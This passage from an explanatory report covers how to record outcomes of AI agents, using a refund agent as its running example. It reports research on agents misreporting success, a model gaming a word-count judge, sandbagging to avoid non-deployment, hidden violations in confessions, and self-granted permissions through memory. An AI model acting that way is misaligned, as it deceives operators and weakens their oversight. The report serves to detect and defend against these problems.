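3. A refund of the right amount to the wrong customer, which should fail.
4. A correct refund that took an unusual route, which should pass.

Zhu and colleagues recommend a similar test with a program that solves the task correctly. They also suggest investigating surprising patterns, such as agents that fail only the easy tasks. A flawed check is still easier to deal with than a flawed self-report, because the operator can inspect it, correct it and rerun it on old cases if they have kept the data.

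### Recording "unknown"

Some work has no result that anyone can check in a reasonable time. It may take years to find out whether a research proposal was good, and good advice can lead to a bad outcome. In other cases a result exists but the shop can't get it, because a bank doesn't answer or a log is missing. The entry should then read "unknown", because "success" would again add a guess in the agent's favour to the record.

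Suppose the shop can confirm 700 of the refund agent's successes and 100 of its failures, but can't determine the outcome of the other 200 cases. Half of those 200 actually succeeded, so the agent's true success rate is 80%.

| Treatment of the 200 unknown cases | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 90% |
| Leave them out | 87.5% |
| Count them as failures | 70% |

Counting the unknown cases as successes gets the agent promoted. Leaving them out also overstates the success rate, because failures are more common among the unknown cases than among the rest. The shop doesn't know this, so it can justify only a range from 70% to 90%. It can narrow the range by investigating a random sample of the unknown cases more thoroughly. If it ignores them, an agent could improve its record by leaving more of its failures impossible to check.

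Atinafu and Cohen used a similar label in their study. In 11 of 240 runs with a harmless agent that changed nothing, the reported score differed from the reference score. They labelled these runs inconclusive because a mismatch alone isn't evidence of tampering.

Even when a task can't be checked as a whole, parts of it may have checkable results. For instance, a program can confirm that the sources cited in a research proposal exist, or that the proposal's code runs. The shop can store these as separate results, but they don't show that the whole proposal succeeded.

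A high success rate on checkable work may also be weak evidence of how well an agent does work that can't be checked. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose outcomes couldn't be verified from their test set, as most developers of automatic tests have to. An agent with an excellent record on refunds has therefore not yet shown how well it would advise the shop on changing its refund policy.

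## Recording where each outcome came from

If a shop checks only some refunds against the ledger but records every one as "success", nobody can tell later which successes came from the ledger and which came from the agent. Each entry therefore needs to record who or what observed the outcome, how, when, and which earlier entries it was based on. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets a similar standard for companies' claims about their agents. A claim has to name the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records.

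### The fields of an entry

Suppose the agent tells a customer on 3 March that a $60 refund has gone through, and the bank rejects the transfer two days later. The shop's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Case 4127: refund $60 for returned shoes to the card used for the order | Order system |
| Agent version | Refund agent 2.3, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools | Software that runs the agent |
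| Claimed outcome | Success: "your refund has gone through", 3 March, 14:02 | Refund agent |
| Observed outcome | Failure: the bank rejected the transfer on 5 March, and no money reached the card | Checking program |
| Observer | Ledger check, version 1.4 | Checking program |
| Method | Searched the payment processor's ledger for the card and amount in the order, among refunds requested from the agent's account | Checking program |
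| Time of observation | 8 March, 14:05, after the five-day waiting period | Checking program |
| Source entries | The order and two ledger lines, one for the request and one for the rejection | Checking program |
| Who could write to the sources | The order system and the payment processor; the agent can affect the ledger only by requesting a refund | Checking program, using the shop's list of permissions |

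The observed outcome reads "pending" until the check runs. If a dashboard showed the agent's claim wherever the observation was missing, it would count this case as a success for five days, and it would permanently count any case that nobody checked as a success.

The check searches for the card and amount in the shop's own order, so it doesn't depend on a transaction number from the agent. The version numbers let the shop separate the results of different agents and rerun a faulty check on old cases.

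The entry also has to include details such as the amount and the card. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a whole class of questions unanswerable, however many events the log contains. Zhao found such a gap in a draft internet standard for agents' identities and permissions, whose minimum log fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log like that would show that the agent had issued a refund, but not that the money went to the wrong customer.

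### Two stores with different writers

The shop keeps the agent's claims and the observed outcomes in separate databases, linked by case number. The agent can add entries to the claims database. Only the checking program can write to the outcomes database, and the agent can't read it, because the results could reveal how the check works. A model judge's grades are opinions about a transcript, so they stay out of the outcomes database too. The shop can keep them with the agent's claims, under an account the agent can't use.

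Database permissions are a much stronger safeguard than telling the agent to record only confirmed results, because they still work when the agent mistakes "accepted" for "paid" and treats the result as confirmed. Some designs for agents' long-term memory use a similar separation. For example, *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) keeps facts tied to a source apart from inferences that may need revision.

Ahamie's *Sensor isolation* describes software that enforces part of this. The software requires a source for each outcome. Before it stores the outcome, a guard function checks whether the agent in that run can write to that source. If the agent can, the software raises an error and stores nothing. For example, if an agent can edit a project tracker, the software won't accept the tracker's "closed" status as that agent's outcome. The software also keeps the answers to its tests in storage that the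 agent has no permission to read.

The operator supplies the guard function, so it works only if the operator knows everything the agent can write to. If a new tool lets the agent edit customer feedback and nobody updates the guard, the agent's edits can enter the record as outcomes. The guard also receives only the run's identifier and the name of the source. An agent with permission to record outcomes could make up a result and name the payment processor as its source, so the shop still needs to let only the checking program write to the outcome store. The guard can't detect indirect influence, such as a survey answer in which a customer repeats what the agent told them.

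### The weakest-source rule

Most people who use a track record see summaries, counts and scores rather than individual entries. The shop therefore needs a rule that labels each of these as no better grounded than its weakest source. The table shows what can happen to the refund agent's 1,000 cases with and without the rule.

| Step | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closes its cases | "Your refund has gone through", in 890 cases | 890 self-reported successes |
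| A model summarises each day | "36 refunds paid, 4 failed" | "36 refunds reported as paid by the agent, 4 as failed" |
| A program adds up the summaries | "Refunds paid: 890" | "Self-reported successes: 890" |
| A manager reviews the agent | "Measured success rate: 89%" | "Self-reported success rate: 89%; cases checked: 0" |

In the left-hand version, the agent's track record can be inflated without anyone lying or miscounting, because the daily summary omits that the agent was the source and the later steps rely on the summary. The manager then promotes the agent for passing the 88% threshold, although the ledger contains only 800 successful refunds.

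The rule comes from computer security, where it keeps an attacker's text from influencing sensitive actions, but it works equally well against honest mistakes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels data as trusted or untrusted and treats any combination of the two as untrusted. *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents that keep information between requests, applies the rule to text that a model has rewritten. A summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted, so an attacker can't get a message treated as trusted by having a model summarise it.

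In *SPA*, a label also carries over when untrusted data decides whether a step runs. Similarly, the shop should label a result as influenced by the agent if the agent chose which refund to check. Otherwise, the agent can pick the refunds it is sure about, and the success rate would depend on its judgement even if every result came from the ledger.

The shop has more than two kinds of outcome, and they have no fixed ranking as evidence, since a customer's silence could be better or worse than the agent's word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) assumes that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs, because nobody can yet reliably trace which ones shaped it. The shop can likewise list every kind of source behind a figure, without ranking them, and call the figure grounded only if every source on the list is grounded. If a model wrote the summary, the model belongs on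 the list too, because it may misstate correct sources.

Under a strict reading of the rule, one self-reported case makes a total of 1,000 cases ungrounded. The shop can avoid this by reporting separate totals, such as 700 confirmed successes, 100 confirmed failures and 200 unknown cases. If the shop corrects a judge's pass rate against the ledger, the rate is still partly model-graded. It may be accurate enough to use, but the shop should report it as an estimate, with its margin of error and the number of ledger checks behind it.

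### A standard format for provenance

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general format for such links in *PROV-DM* (2013). Four of its core concepts are useful for the shop's record:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a ledger line, the agent's closing message or an entry in the outcome store.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. The ledger check is an activity.
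- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or any program, so the checking program is an agent in this sense, and so is the refund agent.
- A derivation links an entity to an earlier one that it came from, such as the observed outcome to the ledger line.

A program can use something without its output being derived from it. In the standard's example, a painter mixes paint that never reaches the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, if the checking program reads the agent's closing message only to learn that a case is closed, then takes the result from the ledger alone, the result does not derive from the message. But the standard has no rule for deciding when a derivation exists, so a careless program could leave out an awkward source. PROV therefore lets the shop group provenance statements into a "bundle"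 and record where the bundle itself came from.

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extended the standard to AI agents by adding types for agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. Their software captures these automatically as the agent works. Their test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model scores the options for the next one and an agent based on GPT-4o chooses between them. Each choice affects later layers, so a bad one can spoil the rest of the part. The recorded links let a researcher find the prompt and response behind a decision, or list everything that depended on it. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitated the real one.

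PROV records where a statement came from, but it has no link for evidence that supports or contradicts a claim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, add both. They also label each link by its origin:

| Origin of the link | Meaning | Example from the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The software running the agent recorded it automatically | The payment tool returned "accepted" |
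| Inferred | A person or model judged it afterwards | A judge decided that the tool's reply supports the claim of success |
| Declared | The agent asserted it | The agent cited the tool's reply as proof of payment |
| Derived | A program computed it from other links | A report connects the claim to the ledger through several entries |

Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest. They also treat an agent's written reasoning as declared, because it is text the model produced, not an observation of how the model reached its answer. Even an instrumented link doesn't make an outcome grounded, as the "accepted" reply shows.

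### Signatures and append-only logs

Provenance fields aren't reliable if someone can edit them undetected. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. The second is an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. The third is a hash-chained log, in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one, a short code that changes if that entry does, so a single edit breaks the chain from that point on. At the highest level, the writer signs entries with a secret key, and outsiders can verify the signature without relying on the system that made it. These protections add little delay. When Nian and colleagues checked actions before they ran and kept tamper-evident records of them, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

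Anyone who has the key and the whole chain can still rebuild it with different entries. Zhao proposes having an outside party keep a recent hash, called a checkpoint, which a rebuilt chain won't match.

Even a protected log can be false, because a signature proves only who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a programming agent whose software kept a hash chain over its own record. They made the software leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. If the refund agent signs "refund paid", the shop has proof only that the agent made the claim.

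Records can also lose information without anyone removing it. SWE-agent, a widely used system for running programming agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved neither it nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, Dai and colleagues found 19 records that looked complete but were missing calls.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked three models whether someone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. All three models also overstated the share of their cited evidence that came from anything other than the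 agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

A second log, which the agent's software couldn't change, worked much better. It recorded the messages between the software and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. A program compared the two logs to find missing and invented items. With rules fixed in advance and a model not used in the earlier tests, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so long-running agents may be harder to cover. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept such an independent record.

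The second log's coverage also matters. In one experiment, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the model's messages repeated the error. The log of programs exposed the error in all 11 cases because it contained the test's own result code.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls sign a receipt with the service's own key. The receipt contains the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the time, and a status (success, error or denied). The service encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log, so neither the agent nor the company running it can forge or alter the receipt. Figuera acknowledges that services have little reason to issue receipts today, that a dishonest service could sign a false one, and that an agent that never makes a call leaves no receipt. For the shoe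 refund, a receipt would certify only that the payment processor had accepted the request, so the shop would still need to check the ledger on 8 March.

Independent records are most useful when the shop compares them with the agent's log in both directions. Zhao gives the example of an agent whose signed log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. Checking the signature doesn't reveal the missing email, and the gateway record doesn't identify its sender. A person might have used the account, so Zhao leaves that case undecided. The refund shop should look for a ledger line for each refund the agent reports, and for a corresponding case for each refund from the agent's account. The second check can find duplicate payments and refunds to the wrong person that the agent never mentioned.

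### Good uses for self-assessment

The agent's claims can't establish that it succeeded, but the shop can use them in three other ways.

The agent's own inferences can help the shop choose what to check first. Of the agent's 890 claimed successes, 90 are false. Suppose the agent marks 100 of the 890 as doubtful, including 40 of the false ones. Checking those 100 would find 40 failures, while checking 100 at random would find about ten. But the doubtful cases aren't a random sample, so the shop still needs random checks to estimate the success rate.

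The shop can also score the agent's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches its results. If it says it is 95% sure in 500 cases and the ledger confirms 440 of them, or 88%, it is overconfident by seven points. A common measure for this is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. A failure adds 0.90 to the sum if the agent was 95% sure of success, and 0.36 if it was 60% sure. An agent gets the best expected score by stating the probability it really believes. The outcomes have to come from the outcome store, or the agent could improve its score by confirming its own claims.

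Finally, the shop can record a failure on the agent's word alone, but it has to check a claimed success first. This could backfire if the results are also used in training, because an agent that loses reward each time it admits a failure may learn to stop admitting them.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that addresses this problem. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking gave its main answer, it received a further instruction to write a confession. In it, the model listed the instructions it should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each, and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty alone, and this score had no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test could therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by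 cheating.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI describes this as a share of all answers, so the share of violations that the model hid would be higher. It would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of its answers, and 22% if it did so in a fifth.

In another experiment, OpenAI trained both the answers and the confessions against a weak judge. The task was to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to exploit this by putting "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly all of its violations.

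Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model that cheats can still learn to confess honestly, because admitting a trick is easier than defending it. A model with a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader would do best by cheating. A false confession might also fool its grader half the time, but an honest one that shows exactly how the model cheated will convince the grader more often and so earn more reward.

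The method is less suited to honest mistakes. OpenAI found that the model mostly failed to confess when it was confused or hadn't noticed its error. The reward model also couldn't check the confessions against known outcomes, so it could reward a sincere account that was wrong.

In a follow-up using an improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues found that the trained model was more likely to name its bad behaviour as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline.

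They also compared confessions with the model's written reasoning as evidence for a monitor. In many of the tests, the monitor did worse with confessions, although some of the tests were about outside influences on the model rather than wrongdoing. Confessions can also miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

Confession training changes the same model that does the work, which could affect its performance. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporter as a separate add-on and switching it off while the main model works.

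A confession is still a self-report, so it belongs in the self-assessment store. If the refund agent confesses that it never confirmed the payment, the shop should check that case first. If it confesses to nothing, the observed outcome stays "pending" until the shop reads the ledger.

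## Keeping self-judged results out of memory and training

A false success misleads the operator who reads the track record. It can also change the agent's behavior through two feedback loops. In the first, the agent keeps its past cases in memory and reads them when it handles similar ones. In the second, the operator trains the next version of the agent's model on cases the record marks as successes.

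Suppose the refund agent has mistaken "accepted" for "paid". If its memory lists this case as a success, the agent is likely to treat the next "accepted" the same way, and its report then adds another false success to the memory. Training on such cases has a similar effect but is harder to reverse, because a shop can delete a memory entry but can't easily remove one example's influence from a trained model.

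### Three agents that reused their past work

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the first loop with three agents. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identified attacks on networked devices. Each started with 100 to 180 cases in memory. For every new task, the agent retrieved the one to four most similar cases and used them as examples. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right under four rules for adding finished tasks to memory.

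| What the agent added to its memory | Driving | Health records | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed memory) | 40.5% | 16.9% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 32.5% | 13.0% | 60.0% |
| What a model approved | 37.0% | 31.4% | 60.7% |
| What matched the known answer | 50.9% | 38.9% | 63.3% |

The driving agent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing. Filtering with a model judge recovered about half of that loss, but the agent still did worse than with its original memory. Filtering with the judge and filtering with the known answers produced memories of almost the same size, 1,161 and 1,178 cases, so the 14-point gap between them came from which cases they kept. The judge approved about 980 of the 2,000 runs, but only about 740 succeeded, so at least 24% of its approvals were wrong.

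On health records, the model's filter nearly doubled the agent's accuracy. The filter was a self-report, the agent's own signal that it had finished. It stored about 1,780 runs, but the agent had answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the stored runs must have been wrong. The signal probably helped by keeping out runs that broke down before reaching an answer. A crude filter can be useful when many failures are that obvious, but filtering by the known answers gave better results with about half as many stored runs.

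Xiong and colleagues attribute the results to what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, whether or not that output was right. To see how far errors spread, they replaced the stored driving paths with the correct ones and compared the two versions. As the agent completed more tasks, the gap between them grew if it stored everything or relied on the judge, and closed if it stored only confirmed successes.

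Deleting bad entries later works only if the operator can recognise them. Xiong and colleagues removed cases that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor results on the new tasks. When they measured those results against known answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. Accuracy fell from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks when they used the model's verdicts instead, which had already let bad cases into memory and then caused good ones to be deleted.

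Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. With two larger models, storing confirmed successes also beat a fixed memory on the driving task. The differences between the four rules on network attacks are small enough that they could be due to chance.

### Lessons that preserve a mistake

Many agents store short lessons instead of whole cases. This saves space, but the model can make a mistake when it writes the lesson. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent makes a mistake and then writes a lesson that recommends it. In the paper's example, the rules forbid customers to use travel certificates to pay for reservation changes. After the system rejects such a payment, the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores the advice to reorder them and try again.

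Three people checked lessons from simulated retail tasks without knowing which method had produced them. When an agent reflected on a single attempt of its own, 22% of its lessons fell into the trap. The rate was 11% when one model compared four attempts at each task, and 5% with the researchers' own method. In that method, two different models each attempt the task twice, a third model writes lessons from the four transcripts, and the first two must both approve each lesson.

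The approval step also discarded good advice. For every 100 proposed lessons, of which 80 were correct, it kept about 66 correct ones and two wrong ones. One reviewer alone would have accepted 40% of the wrong lessons, and the other 32%. Both accepted the same wrong lesson 12% of the time, which is about the rate expected if their errors were independent, so their errors overlapped less than those of the judge panels Kohli tested. But the paper doesn't report how many lessons they reviewed, so the low overlap could be due to chance.

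On new customer-service tasks, lessons from plain self-reflection made almost no difference. The agent succeeded in 76.5% of tasks with them and 76.4% without any memory. The reviewed lessons raised its success rate to 85.1%, even though they were written without known answers. This is the best evidence that models can improve a memory without grounded outcomes. But the method needs several attempts at the same task, and the shop can't refund a real customer four times, so it would have to run the attempts in a test copy of its systems.

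A wrong lesson does harm once the agent retrieves it. Zhu, Qi and colleagues selected cases in which this happened and ran each case with the lesson left in place, removed or corrected, for 60 runs per version. With the original lesson, the agent repeated the mistake in 50% of runs and succeeded in 40%. Removing the lesson changed these rates to 30% and 55%, and correcting it changed them to 20% and 65%. Correcting the lesson helped more than deleting it, probably because an agent that made a mistake once is inclined to make it again.

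Deletion has another weakness. A wrong rule influences the agent's work, and the transcripts of that work remain after the rule is deleted. When the agent later looks for lessons in those transcripts, it may infer the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

The proposed remedy is to keep the transcripts and outcomes but discard the rules. For each task, the agent retrieves past transcripts, works out guidance from them if that seems useful, and discards the guidance afterwards. The table gives the average success rate on new tasks across three models and three sets of tests (household chores, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated).

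| What the agent keeps | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Transcripts and rules | 49.3% |
| Transcripts only | 53.5% |
| Transcripts, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Agents that kept both transcripts and rules did worse than agents that kept only transcripts in seven of the nine combinations of test and model. With Llama 4 Scout on the science tasks, adding rules to the transcripts cut the success rate from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the rate with no memory. Stored rules could do harm for several reasons, such as by taking up space that more relevant transcripts would have filled. The direct evidence that agents reproduce earlier errors is weaker, because Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found only that later rules were associated with earlier ones. Temporary guidance also leaves bad actions in the transcripts, where the agent can still copy them.

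A stored lesson can even widen the agent's permissions. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent "go ahead, no need to check with me" during one task. The agent records this as "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions", which turns a one-off permission into a standing one. If the note keeps the user's original wording, an agent may still infer the broader rule when it reads the note during another task. The refund agent could give itself more freedom this way without any entry in its track record.

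### A store that ends up mostly true or mostly false

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the memory loop under much simpler conditions. The store began with ten records of one figure for an invented company. In the main test, nine of the ten gave the same wrong figure, which differed from the right one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, a program drew eight records at random, prompted the model for the figure, and added the model's answer to the store without removing any records.

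Nearly all runs ended close to one of two extremes. Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with more than half of the records false, 39 with less than a third false, and eight in between. The average share of false records was 79%, but fewer than one run in ten ended within 10 percentage points of that. An operator who averaged over many agents' memories could therefore get a figure that described hardly any of them.

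The outcome often depended on the first few answers. In each of two runs with the same model, seven of the first eight records it read were false. The store ended 7% false in the run where the model gave the right figure anyway, and 99% false in the run where it repeated the wrong one. These were the model's two most extreme runs. Even when only one of the ten starting records was false, one model's store ended mostly false in half of 20 runs.

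Chen and colleagues then added 15 confirmed records to each run, at different times.

| When the 15 confirmed records entered the store | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| In the first 15 steps | 20% |
| Evenly spread over the 150 steps | 33% |
| In the last 15 steps | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

Early checks help more because the store is still small. Adding 15 true records to a store of ten cuts the share of false records to 40% of what it was (10 ÷ 25), while adding them to a store of 145 cuts it only to 91% (145 ÷ 160). The percentages in the table are unreliable because each comes from only 15 runs. In a larger test with 220 runs, 79% of the runs without checks ended mostly false, instead of 47%, but the order of the three schedules stayed the same.

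The effect of a consistency filter, which admits a new answer only if the majority supports it, depended on what the store already contained. The filter helped or made no difference when the store began mostly true. When the store began mostly false, it admitted the false figure and rejected the correction, and every model's store ended about 99% false. The two reviewers in *Beyond Self-Reflection* avoided this by comparing each lesson with the task's rules and the system's responses instead of with earlier lessons.

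Marking where each record came from helped only when the marks were related to whether the record was true, and in this store they usually weren't. The label "written by the agent" gives the model no reason to prefer one of the agent's records to another. The provenance fields in the shop's record are useful here mainly because they identify the cases the ledger has confirmed.

These results need careful interpretation because the models could not have learned anything about an invented company from training. In a test with 36 real capital cities where every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the least familiar capitals and 41% for the most familiar, compared with 100% for invented facts. A refund is closer to an invented fact, since a model can't learn from training whether a particular customer received $60. Using a larger model did not prevent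 the problem either, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's store held mostly false records at the end of all 20 of its runs.

Random retrieval is a bigger limitation, because most real memory systems rank records by similarity to the question. When Chen and colleagues ranked records this way, 3% of the mostly true stores ended mostly false, compared with 53% under random retrieval. However, all of the mostly false stores stayed mostly false. This test covered two models with ten runs each. The tests of the filter and the marks used only three starting points per model.

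### How a model loses variety when it learns from itself

Researchers have studied the training loop for longer, mostly in work on model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-generated data lose variety and accuracy. In the simplest case, the model is a normal distribution (a bell curve), which has only two parameters, the mean μ and the variance σ², a measure of how widely the values spread.

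In each round, we draw *n* samples from the current distribution, calculate their mean and variance, and use these as the distribution for the next round. The variance of the samples is their average squared distance from their own mean, *x̄*. The sum of these squared distances can be rewritten as

Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − μ)² − *n*(*x̄* − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is *n*σ², because each sample contributes σ². The second is σ² on average, because the mean of *n* samples has a variance of σ²/*n*. The difference is (*n* − 1)σ², and dividing it by *n* gives

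expected variance after one round = (1 − 1/*n*) × σ²

The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted curve is slightly too narrow. The next round starts from this narrower curve and loses the same proportion again:

expected variance after *t* rounds = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ × σ²

With *n* = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, remains. A typical run keeps only about 13%, and the average is higher because a few runs keep a large variance. The mean also drifts because each round adds sampling error, and after 100 rounds it has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

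Rare values disappear first. About 4.6% of the original samples lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, only 0.1% of new samples lie that far out. In the refund shop, the lost values could be unusual cases, such as an order that a customer paid for with two cards.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, as statisticians usually do, corrects the expected variance but doesn't prevent collapse. The average variance over many runs then stays at 100% of its starting value, but in a typical run it still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that collapse is certain with this kind of refitting unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stays in the training set.

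Ott credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with formalising the term "model collapse". They showed that generative models trained on their predecessors' output first lose rare patterns, though average performance can still look stable. Later, the models become less varied and less accurate overall. The first stage might therefore not show up in an agent's success rate.

### Keeping real data in the training set

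In the example above, each round's samples replace the previous ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that the damage stays bounded if developers keep the original real data and add each round's generated data to it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives a bound for the normal distribution. If developers start with 100 real samples and discard nothing, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, however much generated data they add. If each round's samples replace the previous ones, it falls to 37% after 100 rounds.

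Accumulating generated data only preserves what the model learned from the original sample. If those 100 samples happened to have too high a mean, the model keeps that error, and it needs new real data to get closer to the truth. Turgeman and Tirer work out exactly how much it needs when nobody labels which samples are real. For each round, they multiply two fractions:

real share of the new batch × new batch's share of all the data so far

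The fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if the sum of these products over all rounds grows without limit. Any constant share of real data, even 1%, satisfies this condition. The share can also shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. If all batches are the same size, the second fraction is roughly 1/*t* in round *t*. In that case, a real share of 1/ln *t* (22% in round 100 and 11% in round 10,000) is enough, but a share of 1/√*t* (10% in round 100 and 1% in round 10,000) shrinks too quickly.

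This guarantee concerns the very long run. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean falls as fast as it would with real data alone. Above half, the error falls more slowly as the generated share grows. With 90% generated data, halving the squared error eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for real data. Developers can therefore save a lot of time if they can tell real samples from generated ones, as an operator with good provenance records can.

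The theory covers a normal distribution, though Turgeman and Tirer also found a matching pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator with different shares of real data. A more important difference for the refund shop is that their generated samples are random and unfiltered, while a shop that trains only on cases its judge has approved also introduces the judge's selection errors.

### Filtering moves the error to the verifier

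Developers often have a model generate many answers, then train it on those that pass a check. The check, or verifier, may be a known answer, a program that runs code, or another model. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) analysed this method for linear regression, where the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Their verifier accepts a generated answer if it lies within a set distance of the truth. When developers update the whole model and this distance is small enough relative to the randomness in the generated answers, each round shrinks the model's original error by a constant factor.

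A stricter limit does not always help, because it leaves fewer examples, and those may be mostly ones the model already handled well. When the developers updated only part of the model, as they often do to save computing power, the error first fell and then rose as the limit became stricter. Some extra randomness in the generated answers helped, because it produced correct answers that the model would otherwise rarely have given.

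The refund agent has the same problem. If the shop trains it only on its own confirmed successes, it gets many examples of easy refunds and few of the kinds it tends to get wrong. The shop could fill the gap with cases that its employees solved after the agent had failed.

Sheen and Zhou assume a verifier that measures the error exactly, as a ledger nearly does for refunds. The usual objection to filtering is that most verifiers are far less accurate, so the model learns their mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) supports this objection with theory and experiments. Filtering improves the model at first by removing some of the random error. Over many rounds, however, the model converges to the verifier's own estimate, so a biased verifier leads it away from the truth.

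A small calculation with the refund agent shows how both can happen. Of its 1,000 cases, 800 succeed, 100 fail with an error message, and 100 fail silently because the bank later rejects the transfer. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the successes, 10% of the failures with an error message, and 98% of the silent failures. It could pass silent failures slightly more often than successes because they end in a clean confirmation, while some real successes include retries and warnings. In each round, the shop trains a new agent only on the cases the judge passed, and the new agent reproduces the mix of behaviour in those cases.

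| Rounds of training | Real successes | Silent failures | Success rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 87% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 95% |
| 20 | 81% | 19% | 96% |
| 50 | 63% | 37% | 96% |

Training first removes failures that produce an error message, and the agent really improves. After that, the judge's small bias toward silent failures adds up over later rounds, and the agent gets worse while its recorded success rate stays above the shop's 88% threshold. A stronger bias would cause this in far fewer rounds.

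The shop would not have seen the problem in the judge's overall false-positive rate, which starts at 54%, well below the 95% of real successes that the judge passes. The long-run result depends on whether the judge passes any one kind of failure more often than real success. If the judge passed only 80% of the silent failures, their share would shrink with each round and the training would help. Real training doesn't copy behaviour as exactly as this calculation assumes, but the calculation is still a reason to measure the judge on each kind of failure before training on its verdicts.

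### What may enter memory and training

The error in a count of successes grows only when the agent reuses misjudged cases as examples. Without reuse, 90 false successes in the shop's record are still 90 a year later, and a ledger check can correct the total. Reuse also makes the correction for the judge's errors unreliable, because the agent's remaining failures are increasingly of the kind the judge misses.

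This can happen faster through memory than through training. Training averages over thousands of cases, so a few false ones have little effect. An agent reading its memory sees only a handful of cases at a time, so a single false one can determine what it does next. The shop therefore needs rules for both, and the following would suit the refund agent.

| Material | Agent's memory | Training data |
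|---|---|---|
| Success that the ledger confirms | Yes | Yes |
| Failure that the ledger confirms | Yes, clearly marked as a failure | Only as an example to avoid, or with an employee's correct solution |
| Success that only the agent or a judge reports | No | No |
| Case still in its waiting period | No | No |
| Lesson the agent wrote | For the current task only, unless a person has checked it against confirmed cases | No |
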